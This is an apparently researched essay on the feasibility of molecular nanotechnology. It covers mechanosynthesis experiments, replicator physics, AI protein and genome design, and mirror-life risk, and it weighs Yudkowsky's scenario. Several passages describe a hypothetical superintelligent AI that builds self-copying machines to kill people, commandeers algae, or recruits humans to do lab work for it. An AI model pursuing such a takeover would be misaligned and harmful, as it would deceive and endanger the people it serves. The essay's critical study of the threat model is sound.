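Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs this way, 18 carbon atoms in all, to form an X. They also put a molecule under a pair already in place and added two more carbon atoms to the pair, making a chain of four. By repeating these operations, they built two four-carbon chains side by side. Their success rates for the four steps were as follows.

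| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. Because some of the samples are small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 84%. Nine of the 24 failures happened when the molecule pulled a hydrogen atom off a neighbouring site. Another 11 were one-off results whose causes the team could not identify.

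The success rates are higher than the bond energies would suggest. Cowie and colleagues calculate that the germanium–carbon bond the tool has to break is very slightly stronger than the new carbon–silicon bond (5.200 against 5.139 electronvolts). The carbon stayed more than nine times in ten, although those figures alone might suggest that it would leave with the tool at least as often as it stayed. This is good news for mechanosynthesis, but it also means that simple calculations of bond strength are a poor guide to which reactions will work. Someone planning a factory around dozens of reactions would probably have to test each one.

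The same tool did much worse on silicon without the hydrogen coating. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion preprint from June, that it deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 trials (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The carbon can bond in many places on a bare chip, whereas on a coated chip only the two silicon atoms the operator has uncovered are ready to react. On bare silicon, the team could rarely build a planned structure that took more than about five steps.

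Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin (−196°C), the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit, removing about ten atoms one after another. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they saw it in the next image and removed it.

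That redesign is probably the most encouraging result in the three preprints. The team predicted that a change to the molecule would favour one reaction over another, and when they made the change, it did. Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection also looks weaker now that a tool has released its cargo as intended hundreds of times, although his doubt about the number of usable reactions remains. So far there are only about four: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair and extending it.

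### How reliable are these results?

All three papers come from one company. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author works or has worked there, and that the company has filed patents and hopes to sell the technology. The underlying data are not public because they are the company's intellectual property, though it will consider requests from other academics. The team also used Microsoft Copilot to anticipate peer reviewers' comments, but this does not replace peer review.

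Future Timeline (2026) reported in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called it "pre-publication" in July. The most detailed outside assessment is Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a careful but sympathetic review from a cryonics website whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients. It lists independent replication among the remaining steps. An assessment from a surface scientist who doubts the whole enterprise, as Moriarty did, would count for more.

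Identifying the carbon structures also depends partly on interpretation. An STM maps electrons and doesn't show which element each atom is, so Cowie and colleagues identify each product by comparing its image with a simulated one. The images match closely for a single pair of carbon atoms. The team also cites evidence that the same structure can be made from acetylene gas, but that evidence comes from an unpublished manuscript by the company's own staff. The identification of the four-carbon chain is less certain because nobody had reported the structure before, and the simulated image has a feature missing from the real one. The team attributes this difference to the microscope's limited resolution.

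Still, the basic claim is probably true, because the team reports hundreds of trials, counts its failures, and describes conditions under which the method works badly. The exact percentages are less certain until another laboratory has tried to reproduce them.

If the results hold up, some of the judgements made in 2023 were wrong. The field was not nearly dead, placing a pair of carbon atoms was not too hard, at least on silicon, and one laboratory now routinely places atoms from a tool at a chosen site. Moriarty found that nobody had built a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and whether anyone has done so since depends on whether a chain of four atoms counts as one. Nobody has used the new method on diamond, the material on which his group failed.

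The 60-year estimate is harder to judge, because it was titotal's guess about nanofactories and none of these papers describes anything close to one. But the guess assumed that research would continue at its current rate, and more research was under way than he could see. Drexler had complained that the experiments were missing because nobody was running a focused programme, and results did come once someone ran one. Even so, the company took roughly 15 years to place its first few carbon atoms, which fits Richard Jones's view that the science is simply hard.

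### From eight atoms to a cubic micrometre

Suppose building a machine part takes 1,000 steps and each one works 93% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is about one in 3 × 10³¹. For an even chance of success, each step could fail no more than about once in 1,400 attempts. Blue and colleagues' 100 successes out of 100 can't establish this reliability, because a tool that failed 3% of the time would still succeed 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

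Error correction makes the problem far less severe. If the operator could spot and undo every mistake before going on, 1,000 good steps would take only about 1,075 attempts plus the repairs. Inverted-mode microscopy is well suited to spotting mistakes because the operator already takes a picture after every attempt. Undoing them is harder. Picking up a stray silicon atom is a start, but a builder working in carbon would also need a reliable way to remove misplaced carbon without damaging the atoms around it.

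Speed is a bigger problem. The Ottawa team works on one site at a time and takes several pictures for every transfer. An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gives some idea of how fast an automated microscope can go. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used AI to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper. One program finds the molecules in the microscope's image. Another learns by trial and error which voltage, current and speed will push a molecule to its target without damaging the tip.

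According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which carries the US Department of Energy's account, the system arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb. Electrons on the copper then behaved as they do in graphene, as intended. The system made about 900 moves over 25 hours. Each move lasted roughly a minute, but each molecule in the finished pattern required about 24 moves and some 40 minutes. A person still had to repair the tip occasionally.

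The Oak Ridge system only slides molecules across a flat surface, as Eigler and Schweizer did with xenon atoms. It makes no strong bonds and does not build upwards. It also wasn't the first to work without a human operator. Robert Celotta, Joseph Stroscio and colleagues at NIST, the US standards laboratory, had already used autonomous motion algorithms to assemble structures from single atoms and molecules on copper. Oak Ridge's advance is a program that learns how to move the molecules.

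Assume, generously, that a microscope could place one carbon pair every minute without stopping or failing. A cubic micrometre of diamond, about the volume of a small bacterium, contains roughly 1.76 × 10¹¹ atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 88 billion minutes, or about 170,000 years. A million microscopes working in parallel could do it in about two months, if someone could then join the million pieces together. In Drexler's calculations, each device performs a million operations a second, 60 million times faster than the assumed microscope, so one device would finish the cube in about a day.

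The microscope is slow because it is a large instrument that has to stop and take pictures, not because a law of physics limits its pace. A much smaller arm could in principle move much faster, but nobody has built one. The arm described in *Nanosystems* would contain about four million atoms, so building it at one pair of atoms a minute would take nearly four years, even if every reaction it required were already known.

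The low temperatures in these experiments are less of an obstacle than they seem. Cowie and colleagues placed their carbon at 4 kelvin, and Blue and colleagues have shown that silicon removal works at 77 kelvin. Room temperature is nearly four times that, and no one has shown that these tools would stay reliable there. Biostasis points out that a product needn't operate in the conditions in which it is made. Computer chips, for example, are made in vacuum chambers but work on a desk. That is a fair reply for a factory, which can keep its workshop cold, but not for a machine that has to copy itself outdoors.

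Self-copying is the furthest away. The Ottawa team makes its molecular tools by ordinary chemistry in glass flasks and uses each one for a single transfer. The tools cannot pick up more carbon. To copy itself, a machine would have to make and reload its own tools as well as build the arms that hold them. Freitas and Merkle describe reactions for making and recharging all nine tools in their set, but those reactions have only been calculated.

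## Could designed machines greatly outperform living cells?

Living things are the only machines today that copy themselves from raw materials. A bacterium gathers what it needs, makes all of its own parts and divides, and some species do this in under 20 minutes. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine that can also copy itself from raw materials but is much tougher and deadlier than a bacterium. His general argument for expecting such a machine to be possible doesn't depend on the designs in *Nanosystems*.

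### Strong bonds and weak ones

The argument begins with natural selection, which works through small mutations that each have to be an improvement when they appear. A freely rotating wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so evolution has rarely produced the pair. Yudkowsky knows of three cases, including the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail. An engineer can design both parts together.

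Yudkowsky thinks the same handicap explains what life is made of. A protein is a long chain that folds into a working shape, and the forces holding the folds in place are much weaker than covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. A loosely held chain will often still fold into something useful after a small mutation. Small changes to rigid, strongly bonded structures are less likely to work, so evolution could have missed such structures even if they were better. He compares proteins to spaghetti held together by static cling, and he began calling his hypothetical machines "covalently bonded" bacteria.

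Titotal, the physicist who reviewed the diamond experiments, objected in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, which run the whole length of every protein chain. Hydrogen bonds, which are stronger than the comparison to static cling suggests, hold much of the fold together, and some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, also have covalent cross-links. Titotal also argued that weak bonds are useful because an enzyme has to grip a molecule, help it react and then let go, whereas a tool that grips with a covalent bond must break that bond every time. An organic chemist who checked the post added that a cell can take a damaged protein apart and reuse the pieces, which would be much harder with broken diamond.

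Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a structure fails at its weakest point. Steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape, so a covalent chain adds little strength if its folds fail first. But he withdrew his phrase that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because the lignin that strengthens wood is covalently bonded. He also conceded that bone didn't fit the comparison well, since each bond in its mineral is about as strong as one in diamond.

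Yudkowsky is right about why flesh tears. But he also described the forces that set a protein's strength as a hundred times weaker than diamond's bonds, and a designed machine wouldn't have anything like a hundredfold advantage over the best biological materials. Other commenters in the same discussion distinguished strength, which is resistance to a steady load, from toughness, which is resistance to cracking. Diamond is very strong but shatters easily. One commenter gave a toughness of about 2 for ordinary diamond and 2 to 4 for bone, rising to as much as 20 in places as a crack spreads, though specially structured diamond can reach about 27. A physicist estimated that an ideal carbon composite would outperform bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten. That is an informed guess about a material nobody has made, but it's a better guide than the ratio of bond strengths. Extra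 strength may also matter less than Yudkowsky suggests, since soft bacteria and viruses already kill people.

### Could a stronger machine copy itself outdoors?

In 2023 the blogger bhauth listed more than a dozen reasons to doubt that a microscopic machine could copy itself, work on fundamentally different principles from life, and still outperform it. Many of the reasons build on each other.

Heat evens out almost at once over a thousandth of a millimetre, so a tiny machine can't contain a furnace the way a steelworks can. It has to do its chemistry at roughly the temperature of its surroundings. Bhauth argues that precise chemistry at such temperatures requires something like an enzyme, which must flex to grab its ingredients. Flexing depends on weak bonds, which fail when they get hot. Some life grows at 100°C, but bhauth thinks 200°C is impossible. The machine would therefore need enzymes,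 a ribosome to make them, amino acids to build them from, and water. It would also need specialised molecules to turn fuel or sunlight into usable power, and more enzymes to make those molecules. A machine with all these parts would be a cell, and bhauth thinks a rigid arm would add nothing useful to it.

Materials are another problem. Iron is more common than most elements, yet a shortage of it often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, so a machine made mostly of metal would often have to wait for more metal. Tiny metal parts also corrode quickly. Carbon is easier to find, but building diamond requires a high vacuum and ingredients reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. A machine that keeps taking in raw materials would also keep letting in gas, spoiling the vacuum. bhauth also sees no way for a machine with a diamond shell to remove carbon from the shell at low temperature, which it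 might have to do to reproduce.

The claim that precise chemistry needs an enzyme now looks wrong. When a commenter asked about simulated tools for building diamond, bhauth pointed back to the vacuum and reactive ingredients involved. Since then, the Ottawa team has reported placing carbon with a rigid molecule that is nothing like an enzyme. Bhauth had also argued that a rigid tool couldn't sense whether a reaction had happened, but the team checks by taking a picture. However, a machine operating outdoors would have neither the team's cold vacuum nor its ready-made tools.

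Other critics complained that bhauth changes only one feature of a cell at a time. A machine powered by electricity, for example, wouldn't have to let fuel molecules into its vacuum. That's a fair point, although nobody has shown a set of changes that work together. Bhauth's target is also narrow. Most of the objections wouldn't apply if living cells did the growing and rigid machines made only the products that cells can't. In the discussion of titotal's post, Yudkowsky himself describes an AI that takes over algae and has them build computer hardware. Bhauth claims only that worrying about this kind of self-copying machine is a waste of time, not that a superintelligent AI would be harmless.

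### How close are cells to the limits of physics?

Jacob Cannell, a blogger who has studied neuroscience and computer hardware, argues more generally that cells operate "close to the critical Landauer Limit, and thus are pareto-optimal practical nanobots", in a comment reproduced in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*. A design is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. In a discussion of his essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says advanced nanotechnology can't have any core advantage over biology in energy efficiency.

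The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. Suppose a single gas molecule in a box stores the bit, with the left half of the box meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it began. Take away the partition in the middle, so that the molecule can go anywhere, and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is again Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives:

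W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter than before, so all of that work leaves the box as heat. No other method can release less heat, because erasing the bit halves the space where the molecule might be. This lowers the molecule's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat released is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

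*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy a ribosome uses to assemble a protein with the Landauer limit. At each step the ribosome selects one of 20 kinds of amino acid. If all 20 are equally common, ln 20 replaces ln 2 in the formula, and the limit at body temperature is 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The cell uses four molecules of its fuel, ATP, per step, or about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 25 times the limit. (Kempes and colleagues assume a slightly lower temperature and get 26.) Copying DNA uses about 165 times its own limit.

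Cells make proteins very efficiently, though there is still room for improvement. The exact efficiency depends on what one counts. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to collect amino acids from the surrounding liquid, which makes the ribosome look less efficient than it is. On the other hand, the smallest bacteria use over ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest, because they keep having to replace damaged proteins. Kempes and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove evolution selected strongly for this efficiency, since most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

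Even if cells operated at the Landauer limit, machines could still outperform them. By the same paper's figures, the best supercomputers of the time used well over a million times as much energy for one bit operation as a ribosome uses to add one amino acid, yet they were far better than any cell at arithmetic. The Landauer limit also doesn't restrict how strong a machine can be or what it can be made of. And life isn't close to physical limits in every use of energy. Crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about 20% into electricity, though it can't reproduce itself as a crop can.

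Cannell makes a similar claim about the brain in *Brain Efficiency*, and it's harder to defend. A brain uses about 20 watts. At the Landauer limit, that is enough to erase some 34 million bits a second at each of its roughly 200 trillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), and a synapse handles far fewer signals than that. Cannell answers that a synapse does something closer to multiplying than to flipping a switch, which takes far more energy, and that most of the brain's energy goes on wiring anyway. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* gives some support to the point about wiring, saying that axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, may already be close to their physical limit.

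Yudkowsky objects that sending one signal involves moving thousands of ions across a membrane, which a better machine wouldn't have to do. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the main rebuttal to Cannell, also disputes his energy analysis. David Wolpert, who worked on the ribosome calculation, likewise expects a neuron to be very far from the theoretical limits (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Cannell has accepted that he should speak of limits on "conventional computation", because a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank estimates that research on reversible computers has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional ones.

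Cannell points out that even a replicator using reversible computing would have to release entropy into its surroundings, because it arranges scattered raw materials into a fixed order. But the four ATP a cell uses to add each amino acid to a protein amount to less than 2 megajoules per kilogram of protein, while the protein itself stores about 17. Even a perfectly efficient ribosome would therefore save only a small part of the energy needed to make protein from scratch.

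### How energy and heat limit a replicator

The rest of the energy requirement applies to cells and machines alike. Making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, because burning the diamond would release that much. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out what such energy requirements imply for the worst case, in which machines turn every living thing on Earth into copies of themselves. He assumes that the machines work and asks how fast they could do this.

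If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing got in the way, a single one could convert the biosphere in about two hours. Heat gets in the way. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of machine, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The time needed for the last round of copying is therefore at least:

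t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the heat released, R is the Earth's radius, and P is the sunlight the planet already has to radiate away. The remaining term is the heat that a surface at temperature T gives off, where σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. If the machines warm the planet by no more than 4°C, the last round takes about 20 months. If they warm it until water boils, the last round takes about two weeks. Drexler thinks nearly reversible chemistry might release a thousandth of the heat, which would shorten these times by the same factor, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

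The heat limit is much less reassuring about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the machines only have to kill people. By Freitas's figures, heat would not limit machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds until they weighed about 50 million tonnes in total, or roughly six kilograms for every person alive.

Yudkowsky's machines, by contrast, live on sunlight and air, so the light they collect limits how fast they can copy themselves. The light a machine collects grows with its surface area, but the material it has to build grows with its volume, so larger machines take longer. Freitas estimates about 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, for a machine a micrometre across and about 1,000 seconds for one a tenth as wide. The fastest bacteria take 900 to 1,200 seconds, though they need rich food. Scarce elements could slow a machine further. Some of the classic diamondoid designs are 8% sulphur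 by weight, while living matter is about 0.2% sulphur, so such a machine feeding on living things might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

### Strength, speed and materials

Physics supports an advantage in strength, although it's probably less than tenfold over the best materials that life makes.

Physics seems to allow designed machines to perform single operations far faster than cells do, but a large advantage in copying speed is still conjecture. A bacterial ribosome adds around 20 amino acids a second, while Drexler's stiff arm would perform a million operations in that time. But a growing bacterium has thousands of ribosomes working at once, and the fastest bacteria divide in about 1,000 seconds, the same time Drexler calculates a factory would need to make its own mass. Freitas's figure of 100 seconds would be roughly ten times faster, but it assumes a working design and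 unlimited supplies.

The advantage in materials is the best supported, because factories already make steel, silicon chips and diamond films, which no known organism makes. But they need furnaces, vacuum chambers and supplies from other factories, and bhauth doubts a microscopic machine could carry these around. Like Jones's objections, bhauth's are much weaker against a sealed nanofactory. Yudkowsky's argument about evolution is a good reason to think there are useful designs that life has never reached, but it doesn't show that any of them could live on air and sunlight and still outperform a bacterium.

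## What has biological design achieved, and who expected it?

Biologists can check a claim about molecular design far sooner than nanotechnologists can, because cells already make proteins from genetic instructions, companies sell custom DNA, and a laboratory can often test a new protein within weeks. Experiments have therefore settled some arguments about what good enough design could do, though several remain open.

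### Predicting how proteins fold

A protein's shape largely determines what it does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that finding the shape a protein folds into by trying every possibility would take far too long. A chain of 100 amino acids, each with only three possible positions, would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking ten trillion a second would take roughly 10²⁷ years. Many small proteins fold in seconds or less, so they can't be folding by random search.

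In the 1990s theorists proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in several simplified models. A fast method for solving every case would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In online arguments about AI, people sometimes cited the proofs as a reason to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold.

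The proofs are correct, but they concern the worst case. To show that folding is NP-hard, a theorist translates another hard problem into an artificial protein, so that anyone who found the protein's lowest-energy shape could read off the answer. That requires only that some sequences be hard to fold. Natural proteins are an unusual sample, because a protein that gets stuck halfway is of little use to a cell, and natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably. If no fast process could reach a protein's lowest-energy shape, the protein wouldn't reach it either. It would settle into another shape, which is the one biologists would want to predict. As with Newcomb's argument about flying machines, the mathematics was right, and the mistake was an unstated assumption about which cases matter.

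Drexler argued in his 1981 paper that designing a protein is easier than predicting how an arbitrary natural one folds, because the designer can choose, from an enormous number of possible sequences, one whose folding is easy to predict.

In his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, and assumed that it could solve protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. He guessed that it might have its first crude molecular machinery about a week later, after the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thinking. He said that this scenario was only something he had thought of, and that with 19,000 years he might think of a better way.

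Twelve years later AlphaFold 2 solved most of the prediction problem in a blind competition. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. They score each entry out of 100, roughly by how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position, and a score above 90 is about as good as an experiment. AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4 overall and about 87 on the hardest group of proteins. A blog post that December was titled *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020), and the "mostly" was accurate. The program predicts a finished shape without simulating how the protein gets there. It does badly on the many stretches of human protein that have no fixed shape, and it wasn't designed to predict how a protein moves as it works or what a single mutation will do to it.

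The people who thought the problem was out of reach were wrong by a wide margin, because AlphaFold, a program that could do nothing else, solved most of it. Yudkowsky was right that enough intelligence could solve it, though he assumed a far more capable AI than it required. But the rest of his scenario didn't follow within a week, or within six years. He can fairly reply that AlphaFold isn't the fast general intelligence he described, which leaves the later steps untested.

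AlphaFold's reliance on existing data also affects what anyone can conclude from its success. Its makers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century. It also used families of related sequences from different species. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, they probably touch each other in the folded shape, so evolution had in effect already supplied information that would otherwise have required many experiments. Nobody has a comparable archive for mechanosynthesis, where the Ottawa team has demonstrated about four reactions.

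### Writing new proteins and genomes

Researchers were designing proteins from scratch before AlphaFold. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold not seen in nature, and its measured shape closely matched the design. Twenty years later the same group used AI to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. About 19% of the designs the group tested worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of its older method. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

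General-purpose AI models can now run much of this process. The AI company Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that its Claude models had designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that the company calls typical. It says specialists have historically needed weeks or months for each target. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic adds that a newer model's designs for three targets bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in public design competitions.

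These are a company's figures about its own product, although The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs in the August experiment. Success rates from different projects are also hard to compare because they depend on how difficult the targets are and how tightly a protein must bind its target to count as a success. In the experiment on the newer model, Anthropic gave the model open-source programs for designing and folding proteins. Operating tools that specialists built is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than working out the chemistry unaided.

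Binders only have to stick to something, but molecular machines would need parts that carry out reactions. Designers have made progress on these too. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes an AI-designed enzyme that can attach to DNA and cut it. The enzyme came from the laboratory of Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR gene-editing system. Its design is new, but it belongs to a known natural family of enzymes.

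Whole genomes are harder to design because the genes have to work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They used models that learn patterns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns them from text. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 of them (around 5%) produced working phages. One phage used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of the phage family, and microscope images confirmed that the protein fitted into the virus's shell.

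A 5% success rate is respectable, because a single mutation can disable even a simple genome. It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves. A review on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, praises the laboratory work but criticizes the preprint for giving no explicit baseline. If a biologist had made 300 genomes by combining parts of closely related natural phages, some of those might have worked too. The team also started from a well-studied phage, ΦX174, and even the most unusual design was about 93% identical to the nearest natural genome.

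A phage is also far from being able to copy itself out of raw materials. ΦX174 has about 5,400 letters of DNA and relies on a bacterium to copy them. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with about 531,000 letters, then the smallest genome of any cell that could grow by itself in the laboratory. Their first design, based on what biologists knew about each gene, failed. They succeeded only after testing which genes the cell could do without, and they still didn't know what 149 of the remaining 473 genes did.

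The difference in length matters because the chance of failure grows with length. Suppose that every phage-sized stretch of DNA has an independent 5% chance of working. A genome 100 times as long would then have about a 1 in 10¹³⁰ chance of working at the first attempt. A sensible designer would therefore test the genome in parts, and the Venter team built its genome in eight sections so that it could test them separately. But this takes many rounds of laboratory work, and nobody yet knows how many of those rounds a better model could save.

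### From instructions to a working result

A correct design is no use to someone who can't carry it out. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The plans were in print, but he found no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. They had picked up what is usually called tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and by watching others, and often can't write down.

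Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about biological weapons in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied past government and terrorist programmes and concluded that money, materials and documents were rarely enough. Results depended on hands-on experience and whether experienced people stayed together, and poor management could waste both. Several programmes achieved much less than one would expect from their budgets.

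AI could weaken this argument if it can coach a beginner through the difficult parts. It looks capable of that on written tests, where leading models already outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short.

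Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing a whole sequence of laboratory work. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did so. A standard calculation from such small numbers gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's, so AI might have cut the chance of finishing by four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

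The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. From the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the chance of success. Someone who expected a modest benefit and someone who expected none could both keep their view. Halving the width of the interval on the logarithmic scale would take roughly four times as many participants.

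The trial is still good evidence against the strong claim that the models of the time would turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about later systems, because its models dated from mid-2025, a year before Anthropic's protein experiments. Novices may also get less out of a model than experts do because they don't know what to ask. The trial didn't test the arrangement in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI gets experienced people to do the work. Those people would already have the tacit knowledge for routine jobs, but nobody would have it yet for a machine unlike anything built before.

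### Mirror life

The clearest current dispute about feasibility in biology concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. In all known life, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 38 researchers in all, warned that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Immune systems and predators might largely fail to recognise one. The researchers also published a technical report of about 300 pages. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that, according to this report, mirror organisms could spread around the world, kill people, and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. They also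 stress how uncertain these risks are.

The case that mirror bacteria are physically possible is unusually strong. The laws that govern chemistry treat left and right the same, apart from a difference far too small to affect a cell, so a mirror bacterium supplied with mirror food should work just as an ordinary one does. This makes ordinary bacteria a stronger precedent for mirror bacteria than the ribosome is for a nanofactory, since those two differ in so many ways. The main difference for a mirror bacterium is that most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Whether it could thrive in those conditions is an ecological question that the symmetry argument doesn't cover.

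Feasibility is less certain. Chemists can make some mirror proteins, but nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell entirely from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Stanford University (2024), where four of the researchers worked, called it "not imminent". *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps are hard. One of the 38, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, says there that it is probably some way off, but adds, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

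Most of the disagreement since then has been about timing and what to restrict. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The chemist Ratmir Derda and others discussed the same questions in published responses, along with how much good the related research might do. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, so too broad a ban would hinder their development. The group planned meetings on these questions for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The debate was still active in February 2026, when Ireland (2026) asked in *Danger in the mirror* what people were doing to prevent a disaster.

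The warning may also have made the forecast a poor test. Katarzyna Adamala was herself working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. If the people best able to build one decide not to, its absence in 2050 will be very weak evidence that they couldn't have. Drexler makes a similar point about APM, but the mirror-life researchers have said publicly that they are stopping and why.

The dispute matters for Yudkowsky's scenario because it concerns a self-copying organism that could be extremely dangerous without being stronger or faster than ordinary bacteria. Many mainstream biologists take this possibility seriously. Their concern lends some support to Yudkowsky's view that an AI would have other routes if diamondoid machines were impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that such machines are feasible.

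### Who discovered the enzyme?

When AI contributes to a discovery, it can be hard to tell how much of the work it did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model, working as independent agents, spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a run of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for the enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. The pattern resembles CRISPR. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments,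 and nobody yet knows what the system does.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that the team had identified the sequences in 2022 but hadn't published them. He had used Claude heavily in his research, and he said in an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) that the model had access to parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages. He also said in that interview that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses.

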